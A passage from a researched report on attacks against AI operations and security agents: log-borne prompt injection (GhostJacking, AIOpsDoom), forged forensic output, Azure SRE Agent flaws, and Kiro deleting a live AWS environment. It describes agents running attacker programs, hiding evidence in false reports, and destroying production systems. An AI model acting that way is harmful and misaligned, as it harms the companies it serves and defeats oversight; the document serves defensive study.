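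A company could close this gap by approving templates for log entries with and without user text, and withholding from the agent any entry that matches none of them. This would be safer, but the agent would never see new kinds of errors, which may be the best clue to what went wrong.

AIOpsShield also does not clean text that reaches the agent by another route. An attacker could submit a support ticket, tamper with one of the agent's tools, or plant instructions in a security alert, as in the GhostJacking attack.

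### Incidents where the stranger's text is the evidence

Removing users' text is a good idea only if the agent can still do its job without it. To test this, Pasquini and colleagues gave a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 twelve AIOpsLab tasks with real faults and no attack, and ran each task three times. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. Later researchers have treated the question as settled. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, reports that cleaning telemetry blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

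The test is too narrow to support such a general claim. On five of the twelve tasks, the agent failed every time even without AIOpsShield, so cleaning the telemetry could not have made it do worse. The tasks also involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user, and an agent can diagnose both without knowing what any customer typed.

AIOpsShield can hide the evidence needed to diagnose other faults. Suppose a new release crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. An engineer who read ten of the failed requests would probably notice that they all came from people called O'Brien or D'Souza, but an agent behind AIOpsShield would see ten unrelated labels in place of the names.

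The labels preserve some useful information. If every error comes from the same browser version, the agent will see the same label each time and can work out that the browser matters, though not which browser it is. If a release moved some pages, the agent could see that one missing address accounts for most of the 404 errors, but it couldn't tell which page to restore. Conventional software could add a few safe facts to each label, such as the length of the text or whether it contains punctuation. That would solve the apostrophe problem, but only if somebody thought to add the relevant fact beforehand.

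Security logs are much harder to clean. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against agents in a SOC, but their defence would often remove the evidence those agents need. An analyst can recognise an attempt to break into a database from the wording of the request, but if a label replaces that wording, the request looks like any other search. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), which presents a tool for searching logs, notes that analysts typically need to reason about lines an attacker has written, and treats removing such text as optional. Decoys are an extreme case. According to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), an intruder can write whatever they like to a decoy that accepts data, knowing that a defender will probably read it.

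Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested milder defences that leave most of the text in place. They planted text in simulated security logs and had GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. As in the AIOpsDoom experiment, blunt orders failed, and none of them got a malicious entry classified as benign. But when the text claimed to come from someone in authority at the SOC, the model classified 68% of malicious entries as benign. Marking each field as untrusted data reduced this to 15%. Adding a filter for suspicious keywords did not reduce it further. The rate with both defences was 22%, though the difference from 15% could be due to chance.

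Summaries were more vulnerable than classifications. When the planted text imitated the end of the log followed by a harmless verdict, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or called it benign. The keyword filter and the markings together reduced this to 27%. The best defence cut the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 27% to 12%. That is a useful reduction, but a 12% chance of success will not deter an attacker who can send thousands of requests.

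Removing characters that attackers use to imitate a log's structure also has a drawback. When Choi and colleagues stripped out quotation marks, brackets and similar characters, forged data in a common format almost stopped working. But the models' accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because file paths and web addresses also contain such characters. Adding a random code to the name of each genuine field worked about as well, because an attacker who doesn't know the code can't forge a convincing field. Four of the six models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. This would help a SOC because the agent can still read all the text, but it doesn't stop a false diagnosis written openly in the username field.

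Another approach lets the agent read the text but restricts what it can do as a result. Choi and colleagues tested a system called CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and applies rules to any action that depends on it. Its strictest version stopped all 108 of their attacks. However, somebody has to write the rules, and Pasquini and colleagues doubt that this kind of defence suits open-ended work such as incident response, where nobody knows in advance which data the right repair will depend on.

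Pandey and Bhujang propose a simpler rule for security agents. An agent would have to name the fields that support a benign verdict, and could recommend doing nothing only if conventional software can check that evidence. For the login from Singapore, the software could look up the address in the company's own list of VPN addresses. A stranger can write anything in a username field, but can't use it to add an address to that list.

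## Security alerts and error reports that carry instructions to agents: GhostJacking

In the AIOpsDoom experiment, planted text reached agents through the records of the application under attack. Such text can also reach them through products that companies buy to protect and monitor their applications. Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up, demonstrated this in 2026 with three widely used services: Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites, and Datadog and Sentry, which collect logs and error reports. Tenet published the first version of its attack in June as "agentjacking" and presented a broader version, GhostJacking, at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August.

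Agents can connect to all three services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside tools and data. An engineer can then ask an agent to look through recent errors instead of opening the service's website. The agent receives the errors as output from a tool the company chose, even though strangers may have written part of them.

### A blocked request that still does harm

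A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. It also records what it blocked, so staff can check whether it stopped an attacker or a customer. Cloudflare's firewall records the text word for word, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*.

SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how Tenet used this record against an agent in Cursor, an AI coding tool:

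1. The attacker sends a request that the firewall is bound to block. The field in which a browser normally identifies itself contains text that looks like a security scanner's report of a fault in the company's domain settings.
2. The firewall blocks the request and stores the text.
3. Someone at the company later asks the agent to review the blocked requests and fix any problems.
4. The agent takes the text for a genuine finding and "repairs" the domain settings, which then send the company's web and email traffic to the attacker.

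The firewall correctly blocks the hostile request before it reaches the website. But the attacker only needs the text to reach the log, and the firewall reliably logs the requests it blocks. A stricter firewall would not help, since it would block and log more requests.

The agent's permissions made the damage possible. It had one MCP connection for reading firewall events and another for changing Cloudflare settings. Without the second, it could have given bad advice but could not have redirected traffic.

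The attack also succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Shah's test of planted commands in AWS logs, the same model never tried to run one. The two tests used different texts and tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to rely on a model's score from one test.

An attacker can also keep rewording a text until it works. Tenet automated this in a laboratory test by having one AI agent devise an attack on another, in separate sessions with no shared memory. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, and eventually the target carried out the attack on itself. An outsider could not normally see a company's agent refuse, but could practise on their own copy of the same commercial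 product.

### Services that accept error reports from anyone

The attacks through Sentry and Datadog don't need a firewall, because both services accept reports from strangers by design. Much of a modern website's code runs in the visitor's browser, so the browser has to report the error if that code crashes. The report needs a key that identifies the service's customer, and any visitor can read that key in the page's code.

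The services therefore use keys that can send data but not read it. Datadog forbids ordinary keys in browser code because visitors would see them, and requires a "client token" instead. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says the company's equivalent is safe to publish. It acknowledges that anyone with the key can send a customer "any information they want", but says such abuse is rare. A reply in *How does Sentry prevent spammers?*, a thread on the company's forum, says the abuse cannot be prevented automatically.

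This position was reasonable when only people read the reports. A fake error might waste an engineer's time, but the engineer would be unlikely to run a strange command because an error message recommended it. An agent might run it, so anyone who can submit an error may be able to run code on the engineer's computer.

In Tenet's June attack, the attacker sends Sentry a fake error with a "Resolution" section, formatted like the advice Sentry's own software gives. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the fake one through MCP. It then downloads and runs the program recommended in that section, with all the developer's permissions. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) says this exposes cloud keys and the credentials for private code to the attacker. In the Datadog version, a fake urgent alert led Claude Code to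 run a command that stole cloud credentials.

Like the false diagnoses in AIOpsDoom, the fake "Resolution" appears to help with the agent's existing task. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that people wrongly expect an attack to look like an order to forget previous instructions. He thinks agents treat the planted fix as the result of their own investigation, so they don't apply a general warning about outside data to it. That would explain why agents still ran the code even after Tenet told them to distrust their tools' output.

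### When one agent repeats planted text to another

Sentry has its own AI agent, Seer, which analyses errors. When Cursor asks Sentry about a fake error through MCP, Seer may read the error first and send back an analysis. In Tenet's demonstration, Seer presented the attacker's "Resolution" as its own finding, and Cursor acted on it.

After the hand-over, a fix written in an error report that anyone could have sent appears to the coding agent as a diagnosis from the company that runs the monitoring service, so the agent has more reason to trust it. Seer may also reword the text, which could remove a label marking it as untrusted or a phrase that a detector would recognise.

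SC Media reports that the researchers call this "agent-to-agent lateral movement", after the way intruders move from one machine to the next. Amazon's pipeline has a similar weakness because DevOps Agent's plan becomes part of Kiro's instructions. Splitting the work between two agents is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent that can act accepts the other's conclusions. The second agent, or a person reviewing its work, would need to see which parts of the original report support the proposed fix and who could have written them.

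### Demonstrations, exposure counts and real attacks

News coverage of Tenet's work often runs together several kinds of evidence. The table separates them.

| Kind of evidence | Result | Main uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory demonstration | 90% success through Cloudflare's log, against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | There may have been only ten attempts |
| Tests of coding agents | 85% success with fake Sentry errors | What the percentage is a share of |
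| Live tests | Agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test program | How many other agents ignored the error |
| Exposure count | 2,388 organisations with a usable public Sentry key | Whether an agent reads their errors |
| Exposure count | More than 2,700 Datadog client tokens | Whether an agent reads the logs |
| Exposure count | At least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up | Whether their agents would follow the planted text |
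| Real attacks | No confirmed case by June 2026 | Whether victims would notice |

Tenet says the Cloudflare attack worked "9 times out of 10". If that means nine successes in ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

The 85% success rate is harder to interpret. The Hacker News (2026) links it to tests against more than 100 organisations, but in Tenet's own summary the "more than 100" are agents that acted on the planted errors, which makes them successes rather than attempts. In a live test, Tenet would hear from agents that ran its program but not from those that read the error and did nothing, so it could not count the failures. The percentage may therefore come from tests on Tenet's own machines.

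The live tests are the strongest evidence because the agents belonged to other organisations and had the permissions and safeguards their owners had chosen, which a laboratory can only imitate. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that one of these organisations was a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet describes the tests as controlled, and it wrote the program that the agents ran.

The exposure counts are much less informative. Datadog tells customers to put its tokens in their website's code, although SC Media calls them "leaked". A public key is dangerous only if an agent reads the reports and has permission to do something harmful, and most of the 2,388 organisations may have no such agent. The count of 48 is more useful because it covers companies that appear to have connected agents to Cloudflare. Six of them are in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies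 by revenue.

Six companies are about 1% of the Fortune 500, but Infosecurity Magazine says that half are vulnerable. The magazine seems to have misread Tenet's figures for how many of these companies use the services at all, which are 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog.

There is little sign that criminals have used the technique. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) says that nobody had reported an incident. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*, from June, says it was unclear whether criminals had used the technique. A company would probably notice if its email stopped arriving, but it might not notice the theft of a developer's keys, because the agent uses only permissions that the company gave it.

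### Who should close the gap

Tenet reported the Sentry attack on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying problem, which it called "technically not defensible". It did add a filter that blocks one string of text from Tenet's demonstration, so an attacker would have to use different wording. Tenet also reported its findings to Cloudflare and Datadog, and says all three companies accept that they can't fix the problem on their side.

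The companies argue, reasonably, that an error report must be able to contain almost anything, because nobody knows in advance what will go wrong, and that Sentry cannot see what a customer's agent does with a report. Sternberg accepts both points, and adds that Anthropic can't secure every conversation either, because it doesn't know each customer's business well enough to tell a legitimate software installation from a malicious one. He compares this to early cloud computing, when the industry took years to agree which security tasks belonged to the cloud company and which to the customer.

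Tenet concludes that the defence has to be at the agent, in software that watches what the agent is about to do and stops harmful actions. Tenet sells such a product, for which it has raised $6 million, so it benefits if customers believe that nobody else can solve the problem.

The services could do more than this dispute suggests. Sentry's *Security*, a document about its MCP server from before the disclosure, lists protections against prompt injection. These check what an agent sends to the server, such as web addresses, but don't cover the text inside the errors that the server returns. Sentry could help agents distinguish its own advice from text written by a stranger by preventing error text from imitating the advice's layout, for instance with the random field codes that Choi and colleagues tested.

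Seer is also Sentry's own agent, so Sentry can control whether Seer endorses a fix that came from an anonymous report, even though it can't control everything a customer's coding agent does.

Customers can also limit which tools they connect to an agent. In the Cloudflare demonstration, reading the log and changing the domain settings required separate MCP tools, so a company can connect only the one that reads the log.

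### The proposed measures

Tenet has published recommendations and a free tool, agent-jackstop, that applies several of them to Cursor and Claude Code. The recommendations differ a lot in how much protection they give.

**Blocking outbound network access** is enough, according to Tenet, to stop the download of the attacker's program and the theft of data. It should work well against the Sentry and Datadog attacks, as long as the block includes the public library from which the agents downloaded Tenet's test program. Developers use that library constantly, so many will want an exception. The block does not stop the Cloudflare attack, in which the agent makes the harmful change through a connection it is supposed to have. Network restrictions can also have flaws. Anthropic has fixed one that Tenet found in Claude Desktop, which let a poisoned document send data out while the restriction was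 on.

**Human approval for every command** could stop all three attacks if the reviewer is careful. The domain change is the easiest to check, because the reviewer can look up whether the company owns the new address without relying on the agent's explanation. An unfamiliar program described as a diagnostic tool is harder to judge. The rule has to cover changes made through MCP as well as typed commands, or it would miss the Cloudflare attack. It is also impractical in automated pipelines, where nobody is there to approve commands. Hackread says the June attack worked in those pipelines too.

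Agent-jackstop includes an instruction to distrust the output of tools, even though agents ignored similar instructions in Tenet's own tests. Pandey and Bhujang had better results when they marked each untrusted field separately, but the attack still sometimes succeeded. Including the instruction takes almost no effort and does no harm, but it doesn't justify giving an agent more permissions.

Tenet states the goal of never letting data become an instruction but does not explain how to reach it. Software outside the model has to enforce the rule, for example by tracking where data came from or by limiting the agent to a fixed list of actions.

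Agent-jackstop prevents an agent's commands from reading stored credentials. This makes the June attack much less useful to an attacker, though a malicious program could still delete or alter the developer's files. Tenet also advises companies to assume that any key within reach is at risk, which is a good reason to limit what each secret key can do. The advice helps less with public keys, because although Sentry lets customers replace a key that someone is abusing, the new one has to go into the same public web page.

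Sternberg recommends that companies list where their agents operate, what data they read and how much of it comes from outside. This is slow work, but it identifies agents that both read strangers' text and can make changes, the combination that all three attacks depend on. An agent that reviews blocked requests rarely needs to edit domain settings. Removing that permission would stop the Cloudflare attack whatever instructions the agent read, though a person would then have to make the occasional genuine repair. The review also has to follow text from one agent to the next, or it would miss the hand-over from Seer to Cursor.

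Tenet considers monitoring the agent's behaviour the real fix. Conventional security software looks for unauthorised activity, but a hijacked agent does only what its permissions allow. A monitor that takes the agent's task into account could therefore catch attacks that other products miss. However, it would have to decide whether a particular installation is legitimate, and Sternberg says AI companies lack the context to make that judgement. A buyer would want to see the monitor's recall and false-positive rate, preferably from an independent test with attackers who know how it works.

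### Planted text in forensic tools

This problem is worse for agents that investigate break-ins, because the intruder may have controlled the machine that supplies the evidence. Nakajima, who works on incident response at the Japanese IT company NTT DATA, attacked such an agent in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026. The agent was connected through MCP to Velociraptor, a forensic tool that collects evidence from many computers and can run commands on them.

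The attacker in this experiment already controlled one Windows computer and planted text in a scheduled task, an entry that tells the computer to run a program at a set time. Investigators routinely check these tasks because intruders use them to keep their access. In another version, the text was in a reply from a web server. The agent received it while gathering more information about a suspicious connection, a normal step in an investigation.

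Velociraptor's results reach the agent in a fixed data format. The planted text imitated the end of the results, followed by a new message from an administrator. Nakajima used this trick for three purposes:

- **Hiding evidence.** The agent reported that it had found no threat.
- **Misleading the investigator.** The agent accused a legitimate Windows task and invented reasons.
- **Taking over the tool.** The agent used Velociraptor's high privileges to run the attacker's program, reach other computers and send data out.

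The last of these could turn a break-in on one computer into a much larger break-in. The agent was more likely to cooperate when each step looked like part of the investigation.

Nakajima measured the success rate only for hiding evidence. He tested four models with four versions of the analyst's request, 50 times each.

| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
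| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed, with a fixed answer format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

These are 2025 models, and stronger ones might resist better. But Nakajima, like Banstola and colleagues, favoured models that investigators can run on their own hardware, because forensic evidence is often too sensitive to send to an outside company. Organisations that do this may have to accept a model that is easier to fool.

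Nakajima credits the fixed answer format with reducing the success rate to about zero, although the attack still worked in six of 50 trials with gpt-oss-120B. The same request also gave the agent a step-by-step procedure and a sample answer that classified the computer's tasks as suspicious, and these may have contributed to the reduction. A model that copied the sample answer would resist the attack but also raise false alarms about clean computers. Running the same request on clean computers would show whether this happened.

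Nakajima found that least privilege prevented the most serious attack, the takeover. Velociraptor has an "investigator" role that can collect the necessary evidence but can't run arbitrary commands. Limiting the agent to this role did not prevent the other two attacks, because an agent needs no special permission to write a false report.

Malware authors have already tried to produce such reports. Nakajima cites a malware sample, described by the security company Check Point in 2025, that contained instructions for any AI system analysing it to answer that it had found no malware.

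Nakajima's remaining safeguard is a human reviewer, who uses a checklist to see whether the agent's answer follows the required format, contains suspicious commands or goes beyond the expected scope. This could expose an attempt to take over the tool, but a false report of "no threat" in the right format would pass all three checks. To catch it, the reviewer would have to open the original list of scheduled tasks and find the one the agent left out.

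## Access-control flaws in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

The attacks by Pasquini, Tenet and Nakajima all work only if a model acts on text that an attacker wrote. An attacker can also bypass the model by exploiting a flaw in the software that connects it to its users and tools. In 2026 Microsoft fixed three such flaws in Azure SRE Agent, the remediation agent it sells to Azure cloud customers. The first let outsiders watch other companies' agents at work.

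### What the agent can reach

Azure SRE Agent does much the same job as AWS DevOps Agent. It reads Azure telemetry and connects to outside services. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Azure SRE Agent*, these include GitHub for code, PagerDuty and ServiceNow for incidents, and any MCP server the customer adds. Microsoft is also previewing connectors for AWS and Google Cloud, which let the agent trace faults into those clouds.

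Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* says that the agent can do anything available through Azure's command line, for any type of resource. Customers choose whether it never acts (ReadOnly mode), acts only after a person approves each action (Review mode) or acts alone (Autonomous mode). Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) says that more than 3,000 of the company's internal services use the agent, which has processed over 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" of them without a person.

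### The agent's own permissions and borrowed ones

Suppose an online shop running on Azure slows down because it has too many visitors. The agent has to read the shop's logs and then start more copies of the program that serves its pages.

It normally does this under a managed identity, an account that Azure creates for the agent. Azure also manages the account's credentials, so staff don't have to store a password. The customer decides which groups of resources the identity covers and gives it one of two permission levels. At the Privileged level, the agent can start the extra copies itself, but it needs approval first if it is in Review mode. At the Reader level, it can read the logs, but Azure blocks the command to start more copies.

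The agent can then ask to act on behalf of a user. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes how the agent reports the refusal and shows a "Grant permissions" button. If one of the agent's administrators clicks it, the agent runs the command again with that person's permissions. The administrator is therefore lending the agent permissions as well as approving the action, whereas in an ordinary approval the agent already has the permissions it needs.

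The agent can use an administrator's permissions for more than one command. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* says the user's permissions "are not retained" once the operation is complete. But *Agent Permissions* says Microsoft stores the administrator's login token in encrypted form and reuses it for every operation in a deep investigation. AWS, by contrast, says its agent's directed actions receive permissions only for the operation a person approved.

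Even at the Reader level, the agent can always close alerts and edit monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription, the unit in which Azure groups and bills resources. Someone who took control of a Reader-level agent could therefore silence alerts.

### Watching another company's agent

Yanir Tsarimi, a researcher at the security company Enclave AI, discovered the first flaw. MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is its official record, numbered CVE-2026-32173 in a public list of known vulnerabilities. Network World's *Azure SRE Agent flaw lets outsiders silently eavesdrop on enterprise cloud operations* (2026) summarises Tsarimi's blog post about the flaw.

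The agent streams its activity live to a server called a hub, which passes it on to anyone connected. To connect, a program needs a token, a signed pass that Microsoft's login system, Entra ID, issues after a login. Each organisation has its own Entra ID account directory, called a tenant.

Microsoft had configured the hub's login to accept accounts from any tenant. The hub checked that a token was genuine and that Entra ID had issued it for this service, but not whether the token's holder belonged to the company that owned the agent or had any role there. A stranger could therefore connect to the company's agent with an account from an unrelated organisation. The stranger also needed the agent's web address, but Tsarimi found these addresses predictable.

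The hub then sent the stranger every user prompt, the agent's reasoning and replies, and each command in full with its output. When Enclave tried this on its own test systems, the agent performed a routine task and displayed deployment credentials for live web applications. An eavesdropper could have used credentials like these to replace the applications' code.

According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, the service protects the agent's own credentials by supplying them for each tool call and discarding them afterwards. This does not protect credentials that the agent comes across in its work, which appear in the output like any other text.

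The official record gives the flaw a severity of 8.6 out of 10. STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026), which copies the fields in Microsoft's advisory, shows 7.5. The scores differ because 8.6 applies if the harm spreads beyond the flawed component to other systems, and 7.5 applies if it does not. The higher score is more realistic because the stream could contain passwords for other systems. Even 8.6 may be too low for some customers, because it covers only the exposure of data, not what an attacker might do with a stolen password.

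### What customers' logs could show

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Its advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on 3 April, the day after the record came out. CISA's entry is weak evidence, because Tsarimi says eavesdropping left no trace on the victim's side. Microsoft ran the hub and was in a better position to know whether anyone had exploited the flaw, but outsiders can't check its assessment.

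Customers have a detailed log of what their agents did. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event, including every tool call with its input and output, every Azure command and every approval, but none of them records who was watching the agent.

Tsarimi concluded that victims couldn't work out what had leaked. This seems too pessimistic if a company has kept the log, since the outputs in it would also have appeared in the stream. The company could search those outputs for passwords and keys and replace any it found, though it still wouldn't know whether anyone had seen them.

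The log also holds a second copy of the same secrets. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* recommends giving auditors, compliance teams and other "stakeholders who need visibility" the agent's most limited role, which can view conversations and logs. If the agent printed a database password while investigating an outage, an auditor checking who approved the repair may be able to read the password too. Companies should restrict access to the agent's conversations as tightly as access to the systems it investigates.

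### The August and October flaws

On 6 August, Microsoft disclosed a more severe flaw, CVE-2026-62830, with a score of 9.9. According to the record's one-sentence description, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Azure SRE Agent Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), the service lacked an authorisation check, so someone with limited access could gain more. Authorisation determines what a person may do once authentication has established who they are. The score is based on the assumption that an attacker could read, change and disrupt systems beyond the agent.

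The record does not specify which check was missing. *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow* (Callahan, 2026) places the missing check in the process that lets the agent act on a user's behalf. This is plausible, but the article comes from Forkast, a trade site that appears to use AI writers, and Microsoft's description does not confirm it. If Callahan is right, a junior engineer might have been able to make the agent use an administrator's permissions without the administrator's consent.

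But Callahan also says that the attacker would gain the permissions of the agent's own identity, which would not require borrowing anyone else's. If so, an attacker could have done much less harm to companies that had chosen the Reader permission level. If the flaw was instead in how the agent borrows permissions, the Reader level may have been no safer than the other level, because agents at the Reader level have to borrow more often.

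Callahan reports that Microsoft repaired the service itself and that nobody had published a working attack. Microsoft considered exploitation "less likely", according to Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for August 2026* (2026), and the only flaw in that month's release that attackers were known to have used was in Windows.

A customer whose agent runs in Review mode could search its log for commands without a matching approval. This search would reveal an attack that skipped the approval step, but not one that produced an approval that looked valid.

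A third flaw followed on 8 October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-69435* (2026) classifies it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to systems the attacker can't reach directly. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

| Flaw | Severity | Access the attacker needed | Possible harm | Evidence of exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-32173, April | 8.6 | An account at any organisation | Reading data | None known, but victims could not have noticed |
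| CVE-2026-62830, August | 9.9 | Limited access | Reading and changing data, disrupting systems | None known when published |
| CVE-2026-69435, October | 9.6 | Limited access | Reading and changing data | None known when published |

### Familiar errors in a service that holds more

An attacker could have exploited any of these flaws without fooling the model, so training the model to ignore planted instructions would not have helped, nor would using AIOpsShield to remove hostile text. Human approval would not have stopped the eavesdropper in April either, because the eavesdropper never asked the agent to do anything.

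Programmers made these errors long before AI agents existed, and the fix for the April flaw is also well known. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher at the Swiss financial company SIX Group, told Network World that a valid token should never be enough. The service should also check that the caller belongs to the right tenant and has permission to use that agent and see that conversation.

Hagenah argues that such an error does more harm in an operations agent than in an ordinary online service, where a flaw usually exposes one set of data. The agent brings together logs, source code, infrastructure state and sometimes passwords, so reading its stream can be like "watching a privileged operator think out loud". In the May intrusion that Sysdig recorded, the attacker had to search one machine after another for the next credential. An eavesdropper on an SRE agent might see it collect much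 of the same information and explain how the systems are connected.

Hagenah points out that reading the stream does not by itself give an attacker control of the infrastructure. The attacker would still have to use what the agent revealed, and an agent investigating slow web pages might reveal nothing valuable. Older products, such as SIEM and SOAR platforms, can also concentrate information and power. Hagenah therefore recommends managing these agents like other privileged automation, with a dedicated identity and least privilege, instead of treating them as ordinary office software.

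Sanchit Mehta, an engineering manager at Microsoft, has since written in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026) that the company rebuilt Azure SRE Agent so that software outside the agent decides what it can reach. The agent receives authority for one task at a time and loses it when the task ends. Mehta says the failures that prompted the redesign "weren't clever attacks".

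This should help when a model makes a mistake or follows planted text, because a forbidden action fails even if the model attempts it. It also makes customers depend more on the software around the model, where all three flaws were. Short-lived authority would reduce the damage from a flaw like the one in August, but it would do little about an eavesdropper, since a password in the agent's output remains valid after the task ends.

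### Repairing every customer at once

Azure SRE Agent has the advantage of being a hosted service, so Microsoft can repair it for every customer at once and no customer can miss a fix. In April, Microsoft told customers that they did not need to do anything. The owners of Langflow servers had to install a fix themselves, and JADEPUFFER's agent broke into a server that still lacked it.

But a hosted service can expose every customer at once. When Microsoft made the agent generally available on 10 March, it credited feedback from "hundreds of preview customers", so the April flaw may have affected hundreds of organisations. Attackers may also find a flaw before the provider fixes it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Allowing Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's login system before the company fixed it, though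 customers didn't have to do anything to get the fix.

A repair also doesn't protect secrets that an attacker has already copied. In November Microsoft fixed a flaw in Azure API Management, a service that controls how programs connect to a company's systems. Kovacs (2026), in *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms*, reports that attackers had used the flaw to target secrets at Norwegian energy companies, including Equinor. Alum (2026), in *Azure APIM CVE-2026-139934*, warns that stolen secrets still work after the fix, so customers have to replace them.

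The same applies to the April flaw. Microsoft told customers that no action was necessary, but Tsarimi advised anyone who had used the agent during the preview to treat that period as exposed and review any credentials the agent might have displayed. Tsarimi's advice is safer, and a cautious company would also check the weeks between the end of the preview and 2 April, when Microsoft published the flaw, unless it knows when the fix took effect.

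Customers of a hosted service can't inspect the provider's servers, so they depend on the provider's account of what happened. Hagenah wants providers to record who connected to an agent and what they saw, in a form that customers can send to their own SIEM. With such a record in April, customers could have checked whether a stranger had connected to their agent and replaced any credentials the stranger had seen.

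## Repairs that broke production: Amazon's Kiro and the patching rush of November 2026

An agent can also damage a company's systems when no attacker is involved. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, stopped working in one region. At the time, engineers were using Kiro, the coding agent that makes the repairs in the DevOps Agent pipeline. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro had caused the outage, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

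### Two accounts of the Cost Explorer outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the servers, settings and other resources the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

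Amazon replied in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that only one service had failed, in one of its 39 regions (each a group of data centres in one area), and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
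| Extent | 13 hours, one system that customers use | A "brief" interruption of Cost Explorer in one region |
| Kiro's part | It chose to delete and recreate the environment | An AI tool was involved, by coincidence |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same permissions as its operator | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval by a second person | Not required | Mandatory peer review added afterwards |
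| Second outage | Yes, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed, that engineers were using an AI tool, and that someone had too much access. They disagree about whether the tool was a cause. Amazon's published reply does not mention the deletion, the most striking part of the story, and gives no duration to compare with the 13 hours.

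Amazon denied a second outage, but its statements imply that a second incident of some kind occurred. It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and in its statement to The Decoder it mentioned safeguards added after "these events", in the plural. An AI tool may have disrupted an internal system, but nobody has published enough detail to judge what went wrong.

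The harm was modest. An Amazon spokesperson quoted by Reuters said the outage affected a single cost-management service, "not AWS generally". Customers could not analyse their bills, but their servers kept running.

### Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused it

Amazon says that "any developer tool (AI powered or not)" or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. Amazon is right about the permissions. The misconfigured access would also have let a script or an engineer delete the environment, and correct access controls would have stopped Kiro from doing so.

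Conventional automation can also do far more damage than Kiro did. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

The permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain the decision to delete an environment that customers were using. A script deletes an environment only if its author included that step. Engineers can make mistakes, but most would hesitate before deleting a live service. An agent with the same permissions may delete it anyway. A faulty permission could therefore go unnoticed for years among careful engineers, then cause an outage soon after they start using an agent.

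Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless the user changes that setting. The engineer had presumably either turned the requests off or approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the requests were off. Either would count as user error, but Amazon could address the first by preventing engineers from turning off the requests on live systems, while the second would require it to make the consequences of an approval clearer.

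An accident outside Amazon partly supports both sides. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course material. The same mistake could also have misled a person running the automation by hand. But Grigorev wrote afterwards that letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

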